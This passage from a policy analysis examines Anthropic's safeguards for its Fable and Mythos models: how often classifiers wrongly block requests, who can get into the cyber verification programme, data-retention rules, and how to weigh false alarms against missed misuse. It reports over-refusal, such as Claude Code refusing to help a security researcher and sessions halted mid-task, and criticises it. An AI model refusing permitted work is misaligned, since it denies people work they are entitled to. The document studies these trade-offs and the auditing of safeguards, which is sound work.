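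That calculation assumes both statements count the same thing, but they may not. Anthropic describes the 60% as a fall in false positives in one place and as a fall in all interventions in another. Part of the fall also came from the decision to let the public use Fable to look for vulnerabilities, which allowed requests in September that Anthropic had blocked on purpose in August. Programmers benefit from the whole fall, but only the part not due to that decision shows that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from risky ones.

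The 85% is just as hard to interpret. In August Anthropic described it as the drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products, but in September as the drop in fallbacks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. A working biologist can learn little from either version about their own access. If nine in ten of the blocked questions came from patients, students and doctors, Anthropic could cut the total by 85% by unblocking about 94% of those, while still blocking every question from a professional researcher.

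Researchers gained little because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 still sent professional work to an Opus model. Fable 5.2 kept strong biology safeguards in November, but by then life scientists could apply for Mythos instead. For at least twelve weeks after Fable's launch, biologists outside a small group of early participants could not use the model's full abilities.

Anthropic's protein experiments give some idea of what users without access to Mythos 5.1 were missing. The model designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, and nearly half the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. To get ten working designs, a laboratory would have to test about 20 from Mythos, compared with 67 to 100 at the usual rates. Mythos's advantage over Opus was probably much smaller, since a later Opus model with its safeguards off did nearly as well on a similar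 test.

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so comparing their scores on the same test gives another measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap that may be partly chance. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of computer-based scientific research, a gap small enough to be chance. For most users, the safeguards now make little difference. But these tests contain a mixture of tasks, and someone who spends all day on break-in tests or virology would see a much larger gap.

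The safeguards have also interrupted ordinary office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened.

### Blocked in the middle of a job

In spring 2026, attackers hijacked a tool from the password manager Bitwarden and used it to spread a worm. On infected machines, the worm looked for the login tokens of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. A researcher who runs the one-person security site AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain how the worm's installation script stole the tokens. Claude Code refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. The researcher applied at noon, citing published work on the worm, and Anthropic approved the application at 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then answered the same question in technical detail.

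The author thinks the block was right, because someone writing a worm could have asked the same thing. But three security companies had already published analyses of the worm in question, so the refusal probably kept very little from an attacker.

Helton, the security researcher who compared verification with bank checks, had made a much vaguer request. He asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when, for example, a programmer saves a change. The error message suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model.

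Both cases date from the weeks after Anthropic added new classifiers to Opus 4.7, when the programme had one tier and few members. Both writers were admitted, and people who are rejected or give up partway through the form have less reason to write about it. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how often security staff get blocked or whether those who are blocked usually gain access.

On its spring application form, Anthropic promised a decision within two business days. In October it was aiming for seven, and its current target for the lowest tier is two days. Even that is too long for a hospital whose computer systems are being broken into. The hospital has to apply before it needs help, which is easier for an organisation that employs someone to plan for attacks.

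The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off Fable 5's safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

No outside group appears to have surveyed security staff about refusals or tested the leading models on a representative set of their requests. OpenAI's completion rates for Daybreak come from advanced requests that the company chose itself.

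### Who is left out

Small teams have the most trouble proving that they qualify. Two skilled people with one certificate between them would not qualify for Red Team Access unless their firm had a recognised credential. Volunteers can apply as individuals, but not on the free plan, and a maintainer who has worked for years under a pseudonym has to give Anthropic a legal name. Applicants who fail can try again after seven days, which helps if they sent the wrong file but not if they lack the certificate.

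AppSec Santa suggests that public work linked to a named organisation, such as articles, conference talks or credited discoveries of flaws, probably counts most. If so, the programme favours people who publish, which most of the people who keep a hospital's network running don't do.

Access also depends on country. After the June shutdown, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible, which suggests that the company did not consider them especially dangerous.

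ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access when Glasswing expanded in June, eight weeks after the programme began. It isn't clear which model the agency had after that, or whether the later restrictions affected it. An agency that advises 27 countries on cybersecurity seems an obvious candidate for the first group if the aim is to spread warnings and repairs quickly.

RUSI, the British think tank, argues that the June directive showed allies they could lose a leading model overnight, and that this will push them towards building their own or using open-weight ones. It points to the European Commission's package on technological sovereignty and to a British industry group, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If more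 countries follow, American developers will lose customers and the ability to monitor how those customers use AI.

That warning is plausible, but many of these projects have other motives, and some began before June. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, so RUSI also goes too far when it says the restrictions leave out every country except the United States. Exclusion looks less harmful in light of RUSI's point that attention to frontier models can distract organisations from basic measures, such as secure logins and resistance to phishing, which they can improve without access to Mythos.

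Contracts also exclude some customers. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will keep copies of their documents, but Anthropic at first required 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that this put safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility", and noted that the June executive order also used a 30-day period. The match is probably a coincidence, since the order concerns officials' access to unreleased models and Anthropic's rule concerns customers' prompts. Still, a foreign bank might reasonably worry about an American company holding records of its prompts.

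In July Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention that they could join the verification programme by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. A software company could use such a workspace for its own code, but a law firm could not put its clients' documents there. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable without retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready. By default, the customer's own staff will do any human review of the records under that system. More than 100 customers in industries such as finance and healthcare helped develop it.

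The remaining gaps are mostly technical or depend on who already has an exemption from data retention. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can join the verification programme only if they have this exemption, because Bedrock does not yet let people review automated safety flags. A small security team without an exemption must either accept data retention or stay out of the programme.

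### Which refusals lower the risk

A refusal lowers risk if the applicant is more likely than those already admitted to misuse the model or let it leak, and cannot easily get the same help elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's rules easily meet this standard. For example, turning away a firm that protects its accounts only with passwords makes theft harder, because stolen logins are a known problem. The firm can also improve its account security in a week and reapply.

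Anthropic's October list of reasons for refusing an organisation includes the risk that someone could force it to give up its access. This concern is reasonable if a firm's government can order it to hand over its accounts, however honest its staff are. Nationality is a different matter, since the Canadian engineer in Seattle who lost access in June worked under the same laws and on the same network as her American colleagues. A rule about compulsion should apply to every government, including the American one.

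Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, because those clients might use a defensive tool for other purposes. This probably lowers some risk, but it could also exclude a firm that only protects an army hospital's patient records. Anthropic would do better to assess the specific work than the client list.

Charging for access improves safety much less. A payment card gives the developer a little information about the customer, but criminals can pay for subscriptions or steal accounts. A $20 plan is a bigger obstacle for a student who maintains a software library in her spare time than for a gang that extorts companies.

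Certificates are good evidence that a testing firm is genuine, but requiring two certified testers also screens for size. Anthropic could accept other proof that is hard to fake, such as a statement from the maintainers who fixed the flaws an applicant reported. Checking those statements would cost more than looking up a name in a register. That is a fair reason for a developer to hesitate, but the developer should not present it as a safety concern.

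The retention rule lowers risk because investigators need records, but Anthropic already accepts the risk of not having them for customers with exemptions. Those customers may be safer in some other way. If they aren't, refusing a similar new customer depends more on when the two signed their contracts than on how much risk they pose.

### How far the remedies reach

Anthropic is providing $35 million in credits for open-source security through its Defender Advantage Fund. It says the grants will pay for repairs to widely used projects, automation that other projects can copy, and attempts to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The first credits go to a few large pilot grants, so a lone maintainer benefits only if a funded organisation chooses her project. Credits also pay for model use, whereas most maintainers lack people to check reports and write fixes. The $4 million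 that Anthropic had already donated directly to open-source security groups could pay for people, but it is only about a ninth as much.

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched two more schemes. OSS Scanner regularly scans open-source projects that sign up, free of charge, using the company's strongest models. Maintainers receive reports without prompting the model themselves, so they need neither money nor verification. They also have more reports to sort through, as curl's team found. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. A small water utility probably needs on-site engineers most, but they can visit only a limited number of utilities. Anthropic acknowledges that its work with Glasswing's partners has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

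Products that return only results avoid most of the paperwork, but the seller can still limit them to customers on certain plans. When Anthropic began running Claude Security on Mythos in August, it offered the product to customers on its Enterprise plan and charged for each scan by the token. A five-person company on a cheaper plan could not use it, although it would have received the same kind of list as a large company and could have done no more harm with it. Individual access is limited in a different way, because it excludes writing exploits.

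For scientists, Anthropic has mainly lowered the price. In August it announced 10,000 subscriptions for academic and nonprofit laboratories, with standard seats free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. Any researcher could also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But Anthropic said researchers in biology and chemistry would still have only its Opus models, so a virologist with a free seat could not use Fable, though an astronomer could. That restriction had a safety reason. Biotech start-ups could not get the seats at all, not for safety reasons but because the seats were reserved for academic and nonprofit laboratories.

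### What a looser rule costs

Loosening a classifier or an entry rule helps people the developer can identify, usually within days. The added risk is small for each user, and any resulting harm may come months later and be hard to trace to the change.

The hypothetical classifier that wrongly flagged about 50,000 of a million sessions and missed one malicious session shows why it is hard to weigh false alarms against missed misuse. If the developer loosened it, false alarms might fall to 20,000 while missed malicious sessions rose to three. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, users would save 5,000 hours, worth $300,000 at $60 an hour.

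Suppose that one in 1,000 missed sessions leads to an attack that does $100 million of damage. The two extra missed sessions then add $200,000 of expected damage, and the change is worth making. If the rate is one in 500, they add $400,000, and the change isn't worth making. The developer can hardly observe this rate, because even at one in 1,000 the looser classifier would allow only one additional attack in about 500 million sessions, and the developer might never learn that the attacker had used its model.

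A developer that relies on what it can see will therefore tend to loosen restrictions too much while there is no visible harm. After one well-publicised jailbreak, it may tighten them too much, which could be what happened in July. Decisions about whom to admit have the same problem. If a developer admits 1,000 small firms, it will hear from grateful ones that week, while a dishonest one might wait a year before misusing its access.

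Some of the harm from a refusal is just as hard to see. Ten minutes may be a fair estimate of what a user loses when a refusal interrupts work on a spreadsheet, but a blocked defender might have found a flaw that someone later uses to attack a hospital, and nobody would connect that attack with the refusal. The example leaves out this harm, so it probably understates the case for loosening cyber safeguards.

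The answer is different for biology because an attack could do far more damage. With $100 billion of damage instead of $100 million, the same change would be worth making only if fewer than about one in 670,000 missed sessions led to an attack. No one can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, so it is sensible for Anthropic to keep restrictions on virology after relaxing those on finding software flaws, even though many virologists are as trustworthy as the programmers.

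Outsiders cannot check either decision from what developers publish now. In August Anthropic wrote that the new biology classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. It did not say how much such content the old and new classifiers missed. The 85% could reflect a better classifier, a more permissive one or some of both. To let others judge, a developer would have to publish:

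- the share of harmless requests it blocks and of harmful requests it misses, before and after each change, on the same set of requests and with outside experts deciding which are which;
- the share of harmless requests it blocks for security staff, biologists and other programmers separately;
- the number of applications it approves and refuses in each tier, with the reasons, the waiting times, and the applicants' countries and sizes;
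- the number of approved accounts it later closes for misuse.

An attacker could not use totals like these to work out how to get past a classifier, as long as the test requests stayed private. The highest tiers have few applicants, so a developer might have to group countries to avoid identifying, say, the only grid operator that applied from Portugal.

Outsiders could also test vetting without waiting for a real misuser to get in. With the developer's agreement, an auditor could submit 100 applications from invented firms with forged evidence. If the developer approved none of them, the true approval rate for forgeries of that quality would probably be below 3%. The auditor could repeat the test after each change to the entry rules. At the same time, it could submit applications from honest small firms to see how many the developer turned away.
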